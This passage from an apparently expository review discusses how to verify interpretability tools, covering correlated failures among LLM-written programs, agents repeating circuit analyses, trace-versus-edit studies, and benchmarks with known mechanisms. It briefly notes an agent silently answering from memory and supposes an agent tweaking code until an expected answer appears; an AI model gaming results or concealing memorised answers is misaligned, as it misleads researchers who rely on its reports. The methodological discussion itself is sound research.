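To measure the cost of this dependence, Nogueira and colleagues divided the improvement from voting by the improvement that independent failures would have brought:

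share of gain realised = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single)

R is the reliability, or the share of cases in which the program or the vote gets every test right. It rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The share of the gain realised depended on how much the programs had in common:

| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
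| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The choice of model mattered most. Asking one model for five programs realised about a quarter of the possible gain, and asking for unconventional solutions hardly helped. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, realised 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. A pair of weak models did worse with five programs than a single program would have. No pair was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98 alone. The most reliable pair included GPT-OSS and scored 0.97.

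Programs that fail in different ways can also share the same fault. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, about whether values on a grid are connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways. Most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Comparing these programs would reveal many disagreements, but the majority could still be wrong.

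Most of the twelve models were small or already old by the time of the study, so frontier models should make fewer of these errors. The stronger models also shared fewer failures with the others, although repeated attempts by the same model still tended to fail on the same inputs. A researcher who wants a second implementation of the head scorer should therefore try a different company's model before asking the same model to write it again in another programming language.

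### Rebuilding from a paper

The agents in both coding studies had a complete specification, but someone rebuilding a research method often has only a paper. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning papers, reports that agents reproduce results much less often when no code is available. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents repeated social-science analyses without the original code, and the strongest models matched a little over 40 percent of the coefficients exactly after rounding.

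*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) varied how much two agents knew about one study with 72 published coefficients. Both could recover the main conclusions from the methods section alone, but not all the exact numbers. Both matched every number when they had the original code.

Perfect agreement of this kind is weak evidence that the method is clear or the code is correct, because an agent that can read the original code, like the one Bai and colleagues built, can copy its choices and errors.

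### Agents that redo circuit analyses

Some agents do interpretability research rather than programming. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues had an agent repeat six published circuit analyses, including those of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small and circuits for comparing years, completing acronyms and remembering which object is in which box. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the parts in each circuit and had to find out what each part does.

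The agent worked on one part at a time. It could look at which words a head attends to, patch the head's activity, or use the logit lens, which translates a head's output into the words it makes more likely. After each round, the agent proposed several explanations and designed experiments to choose between them, often with new prompts. A second step grouped parts with similar roles. Another model, GPT-5, then judged which of the published descriptions each explanation matched.

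The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, though seldom all of them. But when Haklay and colleagues gave Claude a fixed set of results to interpret in one go, without letting it run experiments, it did about as well as the agent. A score based only on the final answer doesn't distinguish an agent that tests its ideas from one that makes a good first guess.

Some of the published answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. They also found that several heads in the object-tracking circuit did not clearly behave as the original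 paper described. Counting every mismatch with the published answers as the agent's mistake would have penalised it for noticing such problems.

All the experiments used tools built on TransformerLens, so every run would have shared any fault in that library's version of a model.

### Answers from memory

Agents may also have read the published answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name-completion circuit, without letting it run experiments or search the web, it listed the types of head in the circuit, their roles and many of their exact positions. GPT-5, the judge, also described much of the circuit correctly, but attributed it to an Anthropic paper with a different title from the real one.

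The agent's ordinary work did not make this obvious. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, although one from the simpler system used the paper's phrase "name mover". Its answers also contained errors, which a researcher might have taken as a sign of honest work.

Claude could also guess answers it did not seem to have memorised. For the object-tracking task, it proposed a mechanism much like the published one before seeing any results. Only a few kinds of circuit are well documented, so a model that has learned them has a good chance of guessing the circuit behind a new task.

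A confirmation is weaker evidence when the agent may be recalling the published explanation. Suppose that 70 percent of published explanations are right, and that an agent working only from experiments confirms 80 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. A confirmation then raises the probability that an explanation is right from 70 to 95 percent. Now suppose the agent's model has memorised half of the published explanations and always confirms those. The agent then confirms 90 percent of the right ones and 55 percent of the wrong ones, so a confirmation raises the probability only to 79 percent. A second confirmation from the same model leaves it at 79 percent, because repeated confirmation is also a sign that the model has memorised the answer.

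Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing the results with scrambled versions. Accuracy on the name-completion task fell sharply once scrambled data made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, so memory alone cannot explain the agent's performance. With less scrambled data, accuracy hardly changed. The agent may still have seen the pattern in the results, or it may have filled the gaps from memory, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

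Haklay and colleagues also tried a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured the effect of swapping each pair and scored each grouping by whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. On the name-completion task, the published grouping scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. In four of the five tasks they tested, higher-scoring groupings tended to agree better with the published ones. The check can show that a grouping makes sense, but it cannot detect a wrong description of what the heads do.

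In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents showed little sign of relying on memory. They rarely identified the papers behind anonymised research materials, and they did no better on papers published before their training data ended than on later ones. Memory is a greater risk in interpretability because so many studies test their methods on the same few examples in GPT-2 small. An agent that rebuilt the head scorer might know that the name-mover heads are supposed to matter and treat their low score as a bug. It could then discover the backup heads while looking for the bug, or it could adjust the code until the expected answer appeared.

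### Do different agents reach the same wrong answer?

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues left out the name-completion circuit because agents might remember it. Instead, they had four models explain the parts of 84 small networks trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. The model that was best at classifying parts chose the right role from five general options 79 percent of the time, and the model that was best at describing whole tasks was right 83 percent of the time. The stronger models usually based their first ideas on what they had observed. They more often went wrong later, when they designed an incomplete test or wrote code that did not run.

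Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code without a fixed procedure. It described the overall task correctly about 77 percent of the time, as often as their own system did with the same model. But it intervened in the network for only 15 of the 31 circuits. For four, it worked out the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Two such agents could agree on a correct description even if neither had evidence about the mechanism, so anyone comparing their reports should also check which experiments they ran.

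In a further test, three models explained a ten-part circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated the descriptions:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had given the best descriptions of the small networks, but here it often assumed that a part caused the answer because the part's activity pointed towards that answer. Claude had no wrong descriptions and GPT-5.4 had one, so at least six of Gemini's seven errors were unique to it. Comparing the three reports would have exposed them. This result comes from only one circuit, but it fits the finding by Nogueira and colleagues that different models are a better source of variety than repeated runs.

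In September, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a different task. Each agent searched a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features for the one that best represents a given concept, and the paper compared its choice with an expert's. For Portuguese, some agents made different mistakes. Claude Opus 5 chose a feature that responded more strongly to its own English test sentence than to the Portuguese one, and GPT-5.6 Luna chose another that did not respond to some Portuguese sentences. Comparing their answers would have revealed a problem.

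For property advertisements, however, seven of nine runs by three models chose the same feature, and none chose the expert's. When Tan and colleagues amplified each feature inside the model, the agents' choice had more than twice the effect of the expert's in making the model write like a property advertisement. But about a third of the resulting texts were broken or repetitive. The expert's feature better distinguished these advertisements from other texts, but the experts had used the same texts to help select it.

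The instruction to find the feature that "best represents" a concept does not specify whether recognising the concept or producing it matters more, so neither feature can be called the right answer. Most of the runs interpreted the instruction the same way, which makes the seven matching answers weaker confirmation than they seemed.

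## Would different specifications or methods expose a shared mistake?

When several agents misread an instruction in the same way, adding more agents does little to reveal the mistake. Researchers could instead have different people write separate specifications for the same purpose, or test the claim with a different method. In Littlewood and Miller's model, two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, because the covariance between their failures can be negative. Software engineers were the first to try using different specifications.

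### Writing the specification twice

Knight and Leveson describe an experiment by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that began with two independent specifications of one program, both written in a formal language precise enough for mathematical analysis. Before anyone wrote the programs, the researchers checked mathematically whether the specifications were consistent and repaired the faults this exposed. A mistake in both specifications would have gone unnoticed, because this was one of the early experiments that counted matching outputs as correct.

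Kelly and Avizienis used three specification languages, but one person wrote all three specifications. Knight and Leveson call this independence "syntactic only". A writer who misunderstands a requirement will probably repeat the mistake in every language. Kelly and Avizienis reported 21 related faults among the resulting programs.

Bishop found that relatively formal notations reduced faults caused by incomplete or ambiguous specifications, perhaps because authors must settle details in a formal language that they could leave open in ordinary prose. Bishop is less sure about routinely using several specifications, because it is unclear how well they prevent shared design faults and they may not describe the same program. Bishop expects engineers to use one good specification method unless they can prove that the different specifications are equivalent. The Project on Diverse Software used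 two specifications, yet all the faults that remained in its programs came from the requirements.

Proving two specifications equivalent doesn't rule out a shared mistake, because any mistake left in one is also in the other. Most of the benefit therefore comes when people compare the specifications and argue about the differences. Even then, as Knight and Leveson point out, the people writing the specifications need a common statement of what the system should do, and they can inherit a mistake from it.

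Suppose two researchers are told only the purpose of the head scorer, which is to find how much an attention head matters for a task. One sets the head's output to zero, and the other replaces it with its average over many prompts. For a head that outputs 5 on every prompt, the first procedure removes 5 and the second changes nothing. Comparing the two specifications would lead the researchers to ask whether a constant output should count toward a head's importance, but not to consider backup heads, which can hide the importance of the name-movers under either procedure.

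### Methods with unrelated weaknesses

In interpretability, two specifications of the same purpose often amount to two different methods, which shouldn't be expected to be equivalent. Epidemiologists, who often cannot run a decisive experiment on what causes a disease, have a more developed approach to combining different methods. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as combining results from several approaches whose main sources of bias differ and are unrelated. The approaches must all address the same causal question, and researchers should state the likely biases of each one and, where possible, the direction in which each bias would push the result. Ideally, some of the biases push in opposite directions, because agreement is then hard to explain unless the result is right.

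Applying several statistical methods to one dataset may not expose a shared mistake. In a study of whether a habit causes a disease, for example, every method may give a similar wrong answer if the data contain a measurement error or lack a variable that influences both the habit and the disease.

Approaches that look very different can also share a bias. Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme, and some people carry gene variants that mimic this effect. If blocking the enzyme also affects heart disease independently of cholesterol, a statin trial and a study of people with those variants would both misjudge the effect of cholesterol. Lawlor and colleagues therefore advise against combining the two, and recommend using gene variants that lower cholesterol by another route.

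Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025), in *Evidence triangulation in health research*, recommend identifying the most important weakness in the existing evidence, then looking for evidence that does not share it. *Causal inference with observational data* adds that researchers should plan this in advance, because otherwise they can select sources that support the conclusion they already hold.

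Interpretability researchers can sometimes predict a method's blind spot. When a head is ablated, backup heads can make its score too low by compensating for it. Restoring a head in a corrupted run gives too low a score for a different reason, when the head only works together with another head that is still corrupted. Low scores on both tests are therefore better evidence that a head is unimportant than low scores from two implementations of the same ablation.

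### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that a new test adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier tests had not ruled out, and that overall difference between methods is the wrong measure. The favoured explanation should lead us to expect the same result from the new test, and the rival should lead us to expect a different one.

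Schupbach's main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water and suspected that their unusual shape was the cause. Grains of other shapes moved too, which ruled that out. Powdered minerals also moved, so the cause wasn't a vital force in living matter. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. These experiments had almost everything in common, and their results were far from statistically independent, since anyone who had seen the motion in water would expect to see it in alcohol. They were still valuable because each one eliminated a particular alternative to the explanation that finally prevailed, that the molecules of the liquid are in motion.

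A correct rebuild cannot expose an error in a tool's specification. Suppose a researcher thinks a tool's finding is equally likely to be real or an artefact of the specification. A correct rebuild will repeat the finding in either case, so the probability that it is real stays at 50 percent. Now suppose a different method would produce the finding 90 percent of the time if it is real and 20 percent of the time if it is an artefact. If the method produces the finding, the probability that it is real rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82 percent. If it does not, the probability falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 percent. A method that would produce the finding 90 percent of the time in both cases would leave the probability at 50 percent, even if its equations looked very different from the tool's.

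A rebuild does satisfy Schupbach's condition if the rival explanation is a coding error. Testing the tool on a network with random weights satisfies it if the rival explanation is that the tool gives the same result for any network. Stegenga and Menon likewise argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that it is not enough for two lines of evidence to depend on different assumptions, materials or theories.

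Schupbach's condition is limited in practice because researchers can design tests only against rival explanations they have thought of. Methods with unrelated weaknesses offer some protection against errors that nobody has thought of, so it makes sense to use them alongside targeted tests. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the "tests" are theoretical models instead of experiments.

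### Three ways to ask whether a layer stores a fact

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain layer of a language model stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Three common methods can provide evidence.

The researcher could train a probe, a small classifier, to predict each landmark's city from the layer's activations. If the probe also works for landmarks it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about the city.

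The researcher could also use the form of activation patching called causal tracing, which the ROME paper introduced. It starts by adding random noise to the words "Space Needle". In one example, this reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one word and a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the resulting gain:

effect = P(Seattle, noise with restored activations) − P(Seattle, noise only)

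The third method is to edit the layer's weights, as ROME does, and see whether the answer changes. Each method can give a positive result for a layer that does not store the fact:

| Method | What the researcher assumes | How this can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Information that a classifier can read is stored there | The network may not use it, or may have copied it from an earlier layer |
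| Causal tracing | Activity that brings the answer back comes from the place that stores it | The layer may only pass on what an earlier layer retrieved |
| Editing | Weights that can change the answer held the old one | The new weights may override a fact stored elsewhere |

Comparing a probe with causal tracing can expose information that is present in a layer but unused. In that case, the probe would find the city, but restoring the layer would have no effect. If restoring the layer has an effect but the probe fails, the probe may be too simple, or the layer may contain the landmark's identity, which later layers use to look up the city.

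Comparing tracing with editing can expose an override, in which an edit succeeds at a layer that has no tracing effect. If restoring a layer recovers the answer but no edit there works, the layer may only be relaying the fact. Comparing a probe with editing can show that the model doesn't get its answer from the copy of the fact that the probe reads. It can also show that edits work equally well where the probe detects nothing, in which case a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores the fact.

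These comparisons satisfy Schupbach's condition for the errors in the table, but all three methods can still be wrong in the same way. Suppose layer 3 stores the fact and layer 10 passes it on. A probe can read the city at layer 10, restoring all the activity at layer 10 brings the answer back, and an edit there can override the old answer. All three results would wrongly support the conclusion that layer 10 stores the fact.

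### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing with editing for 652 facts that the model GPT-J completed correctly. ROME's designers had used average tracing results to choose which layer to edit. If tracing locates facts, an edit should work best for the facts with the largest tracing effects at that layer. Hase and colleagues looked at the feed-forward part of each layer, which contains the weights that ROME changes. They measured how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability an edit achieved:

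rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, but edits within that range still changed these facts.

Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent, the tracing effect 1.6 percent, and both together 94.8 percent. These figures overstate the contrast because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of what the choice of layer explained was probably the failure at the last layer. But the result did not depend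 on ROME's high scores. Across several editing methods and goals, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning gave similar results, so ROME's coding error is an unlikely explanation.

Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task step by step to make it more like tracing. They tried erasing the true fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the answer it had given when the subject was noisy. None of these changes made the two methods' results agree much more. The relationship was strongest when they fine-tuned the model to give the true answer despite noise in the subject, which is the situation that tracing creates. Even then, tracing explained only 3 percent more of the variation than the choice of layer did alone. The same procedure can help investigate any disagreement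 between two methods, because if changing one feature brings the results closer together, that feature is a likely cause.

Two correct rebuilds of ROME would have missed this, because both would have edited layer 6 successfully and seemed to confirm that the layer stored the facts. Comparing editing with tracing showed that successful edits do not support this conclusion, but it didn't show that tracing is wrong. Hase and colleagues think tracing reveals where activity carries a fact, while editing reveals where a change can affect the answer. Tracing had also correctly suggested targeting the last word of the subject, where ROME works better on average than elsewhere.

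Later work has mostly supported the finding. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) treats the limits of tracing as established and uses gradients to choose layers instead. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced the location of the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 XL and got layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the phrasing. They also found signs of an override. When they translated the model's intermediate activity into words, Elon Musk's true birthplace first appeared among the likely answers at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17, the false birthplace was already the top answer at layer 24. The edited model therefore seemed to process the new fact differently from the old one, though these are only a few hand-picked examples.

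Park and Jo (2026) report more favourable results for tracing in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which studies models that fill in masked words in several steps instead of writing from left to right. Averaged over many facts, tracing pointed to the early and middle layers at the last word of the subject, and editing worked best in roughly the same region. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one on disabling parts of the network, supported the same location. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a method can find the right region for facts in general without showing which layer is best for a particular fact. Park and Jo still chose which layers to edit by trying them out.

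### Agreement between a probe and an edit

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case where two methods agreed for the wrong reason. They repeated an earlier experiment meant to find the attention heads responsible for truthful answers in the model Alpaca-7B. The experiment trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads to distinguish true from false answers and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then edits each selected head's activity by adding the average difference in activity between true and false answers.

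Editing these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. The test includes a comparison with random heads and uses two methods, but both methods rely on the same activations. If a head's activations do not separate true from false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and its average difference will also be a poor guide for an edit.

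Wang and Veitch removed this connection by training the edits directly to produce truthful answers, while restricting them to the chosen heads. Edits at random heads then often worked as well as edits at the selected ones, and about as well as training the whole model. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five each matched training the whole model, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

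They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that a location encodes a behaviour. That may be slightly too strong. Location made some difference, since 19 of the 24 single heads did not do as well and the selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. But the probe and the edit originally agreed largely because they shared data, and comparing two programs for the same procedure would not have revealed this.

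### Why methods disagree

The main objection to comparing different methods is that they may disagree because they measure different things. If so, the disagreement doesn't expose a mistake in either method, and researchers could waste time trying to reconcile two correct results.

Tools that score how much each input matters to a model's decision often disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model's output equals its input x up to a maximum of 1, and x is 3. A slight change in x has no effect, so a method based on gradients gives x a score of 0. Removing x lowers the output from 1 to 0, so a method based on removal gives it a score of 1. Both scores are correct, and the user has to decide whether the effect of a slight change or the effect of removal matters.

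*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. It also found that practitioners had no established, principled way to resolve the disagreements, so they might rely on a misleading explanation when choosing a model.

Making the methods agree would not necessarily expose a shared mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a model's training goals, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This agreement may be convenient for users, but it is weak evidence that the explanations are right, because the developers trained the model to produce it.

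A disagreement is more informative if researchers have predicted how each method could go wrong. In one of Lawlor and colleagues' examples, three kinds of study found that lower blood pressure reduces heart disease. Drug trials found the smallest effect, studies that followed people over time found a larger one, and genetic studies found the largest. The likely biases in the trials and follow-up studies would have exaggerated the effect, so those biases could not explain why the genetic studies found a larger one.

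The studies measured the effects of different lengths of exposure to lower blood pressure. The trials covered 4.6 years on average and the follow-up studies 13.2 years, while the genetic variants had acted throughout people's lives, about 55 years on average. Accounting for these differences made the results broadly consistent and suggested that the benefit grows with time. No method had failed, but the disagreement showed that "the effect of lower blood pressure" was an incomplete description of what the studies measured. A disagreement between tracing and editing can likewise show that "where the model stores a fact" is an incomplete description.

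### Seventy analyses of the same brain scans

Researchers can also disagree when they are answering the same question. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020) describes how 70 teams received brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. Each team had up to 100 days to decide whether the scans supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. The teams used their normal methods, and no two analysed the data in the same way.

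On average, 20 percent of the teams disagreed with the majority on a hypothesis, where an even split would be 50 percent. One hypothesis was supported by 84 percent of teams, and each of three others by only 6 percent. Support for the remaining five ranged from 21 to 37 percent.

The teams' brain maps agreed better than their yes-or-no answers did. Maps from a large group of teams were strongly correlated before the teams applied a cut-off for what counted as active. *The Failure of Blobology* points out that asking for a yes or no itself contributes to the disagreement, since two similar maps can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. But the teams' different choices of cut-off don't fully explain the disagreement. When the study's organisers applied the same cut-off and brain region definitions to every map, the results varied about as much as before.

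Seven teams' maps for two of the hypotheses were almost the reverse of the other teams'. The organisers traced four of these cases to specification errors, in which the statistical models failed to separate the effect of a possible gain's size from general activity during the task. The verdicts alone would probably not have revealed these errors, since many other teams also answered no. The reversed maps revealed a systematic problem, and the teams' descriptions of their methods allowed the organisers to find the cause.

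A majority vote would also have discarded useful evidence. When the organisers combined the teams' maps, the result supported four of the nine hypotheses, but only one of those four had been accepted by a majority of teams. The combined result could still be wrong, because every team used the same scans and many used the same software, but it is another reason to compare measured effects as well as finished circuits.

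How much researchers disagree depends on the data and the question. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, groups of researchers submitted 38 analyses of data from fNIRS, which measures brain activity with light. At least 80 percent of the groups agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about the participants as a whole.

### What different methods still share

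Methods can share a mistake through their data even if their equations have nothing in common. *Triangulation in biomedical research* gives the example of a data source that records some patients' outcomes incorrectly, which could bias every method that uses it in the same direction. A probe, a tracing experiment and an edit that all use the same phrasing of a fact have a similar weakness. The Eiffel Tower results suggest that another phrasing could change at least the tracing result.

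Park and Jo tested edits on longer answers and found a problem that a common dataset had hidden. Researchers often test edits on CounterFact, a collection of facts in which about 98 percent of the replacement answers are a single token for one of the models Park and Jo studied. Edits to that model worked well on these short answers but became much less reliable as answers grew longer. The editing procedure had prepared the model for a completely masked answer, but the model reveals a longer answer a few tokens at a time. Another editing method with the same preparation could have passed the same tests on short answers. Park and Jo largely corrected the problem by including partly revealed answers in the preparation.

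Methods can also share an assumption about what there is to find. A researcher who asks which layer stores a fact assumes that the fact has a location and that a layer is the right unit. Probing, tracing and editing each layer in turn will all produce a best layer, whether or not the model stores facts this way. Hase and colleagues suggest a different explanation for why edits work at so many layers: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If they are right, three methods could identify the same layer and still give a misleading account of how the model stores the Space Needle's location.

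## Can networks with known mechanisms replace agreement between tools?

Probing, tracing and editing can all point to the same layer and still be wrong about how a model stores a fact, and researchers can't check the result because nobody knows the right answer for a model trained in the ordinary way. They can instead build a network whose mechanism they know, run a tool on it and compare the output with that mechanism. This known-answer test can catch errors that independent reimplementations share. It also tests more than running the tool on a random network does, because it shows whether the tool finds a mechanism that is present.

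### Compiling a program into a network

The most direct way to know a network's mechanism is to write it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language designed to match what transformers can do. One kind of instruction changes the value at each position separately, for example by multiplying it by three, and corresponds roughly to the feed-forward block of a transformer layer. The other kind averages values from selected positions and corresponds roughly to the layer's attention heads.

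One example program outputs, at each position in a string of letters, the proportion of letters so far that are x. For "xacx" it gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations. Here, the program checks whether each letter is an x, then averages the results so far.
2. It lists the values that each operation can produce. The list is finite because the alphabet and the maximum length are fixed.
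3. It translates each operation separately. The check becomes a feed-forward block and the averaging becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each operation comes after those it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the network's running total, so that variables never mix.
6. It converts the result into ordinary weight matrices.

The finished network has a running total of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the result of the check, and one holds the proportion. Anyone with the program can say what each dimension means.

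Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their variables never share dimensions, whereas many researchers think variables in language models do. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix to compress the running total into fewer dimensions, leaving the other weights unchanged. The x network still worked well with six dimensions instead of 14.

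A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate when compressed, but its layer outputs no longer closely matched the original's (average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The compressed network seemed to store each number's target position as a single value, whereas the compiled one had a separate dimension for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly. Making a compiled network more realistic can thus remove the known mechanism that made it useful for testing tools. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar" for a tool.

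### An answer that depends on the ablation

The paper that introduced Automatic Circuit Discovery tested it on the x network alongside two other programs, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring. Subnetwork probing learns which parts of a network it can switch off without changing the output much, and head importance scoring estimates each part's effect from gradients. None of the three fully recovered the circuit that the paper treated as correct.

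Miller and colleagues traced the problem to the reference answer, which depends on how the disputed connection is tested. The connection runs directly from the input to the attention head that does the averaging. The head gets the results of the x check from the feed-forward block and uses the direct connection only to get the position of each letter. Because these positions are the same for every input, the connection appears irrelevant when its activity is replaced with activity from another input. Setting the activity to zero removes the positions, so the head can no longer average correctly and the connection appears essential.

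The original answer included the connection, as zero ablation requires, but all three programs replaced activity with activity from another input, or approximated doing so. When Miller and colleagues took the circuit required by this kind of ablation as the right answer, all three programs recovered it perfectly. The programs also got perfect results on a compiled network that reverses a sequence. Miller and colleagues had adapted two of the programs to score connections instead of whole parts, so the change of answer may not explain all of the improvement over the original study.

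Neither answer is wrong, because whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking positions is part of the task, which is unclear from the program's text. An oracle's specification can therefore have gaps, just as a tool's can. A researcher who trusted the original answer would have looked for faults in three programs that were working as their designers intended.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

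Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained networks to follow a known circuit instead of compiling them. (The lead author is Rohan Gupta, not the Gupta who corrected ROME.) They assigned each step of the circuit to a part of a transformer, then combined three training goals:

1. On an ordinary run, the transformer should give the right answer.
2. If a step in the circuit takes its value from another input, and the matching part of the transformer takes its activity from that input too, the circuit and the transformer should give the same output.
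3. If a part with no assigned step takes its activity from another input, the output should not change.

An earlier method used only the first two goals. Suppose a network with three units should compute 3x + 2, and the circuit assigns the whole calculation to one of them. The other two units can still contribute to the answer, even if the network is always right and the assigned unit passes its tests. The third goal penalises that contribution. In the main set of 16 networks, training continued until every network passed all these tests on held-out data.

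InterpBench contains 86 small networks. Eighty-five follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of the name-completion circuit. On the main 16, Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods by how well each ranked the true connections above the false ones. Automatic Circuit Discovery clearly beat the original form of subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen result from Automatic Circuit Discovery had about a 74 percent chance of being better than one from subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons on a few compiled networks and circuits worked out by hand had found no significant difference between the two.

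The other methods included edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching every connection at once instead of patching them one by one. For a connection from part u to part v, the estimate is

effect ≈ (activity of u on this input − activity of u on the other input) × slope of the output measure with respect to v's input

This is fast, but it assumes the slope stays constant between the two inputs. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between them. On InterpBench, the basic version did poorly, while the refined version's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of Automatic Circuit Discovery.

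Circuits that people find by hand make poor oracles. Gupta and colleagues also measured the effect of each part of the real GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, and some parts outside the published circuit had larger effects than some parts inside it. Patching the first feed-forward block changed the answer 99.9 percent of the time, but the original study of the circuit did not examine that block. Scoring a tool against this circuit could therefore count a correct finding as a mistake.

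InterpBench's answers also depend on the ablation method. Patching the parts outside a circuit with activity from another input, or with their average activity, has almost no effect, but setting them to zero sometimes does. In the worst of the 16 networks, zeroing a typical part outside the circuit changed the output for 75 percent of inputs, although it had no effect in most of the others. The third training goal stops these parts from carrying information that varies between inputs, but they can still supply a constant that the network's output depends on. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. A head scorer that uses zeros could fail this test because it defines importance differently.

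### Planted faults

A researcher who does not know a network's whole mechanism can still plant one fault in it and check whether a tool reveals the fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several faults in image classifiers. In one test, they trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using images that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds without animals, the network chose the animal paired with that background 97 percent of the time, which confirmed that it had learned to use the backgrounds.

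Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from 15 explanation methods with two versions of the correct map. The first spread all the importance over the background and gave none to the animal. The second weighted the background by the map that the same method produced for the background alone. Similarity scores against the second version ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and the team concluded that the methods revealed the fault.

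The second answer is a weak oracle because it comes partly from the tool under test. A method that produced the same odd pattern for any picture of bamboo could still score well. Some methods also scored very differently against the two answers. VarGrad had the highest score against the second answer, 0.98, but scored 0.075 against the first, where most methods scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Its maps may concentrate on a few details of the background, which lowers scores against the first answer.

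The methods did worse at revealing wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues changed the labels of 10 percent of the training images. They then compared each method's maps of the same picture from two networks, one trained with the right label for that picture and one with the wrong label. The maps' similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a user could hardly have told from a map that a label was wrong.

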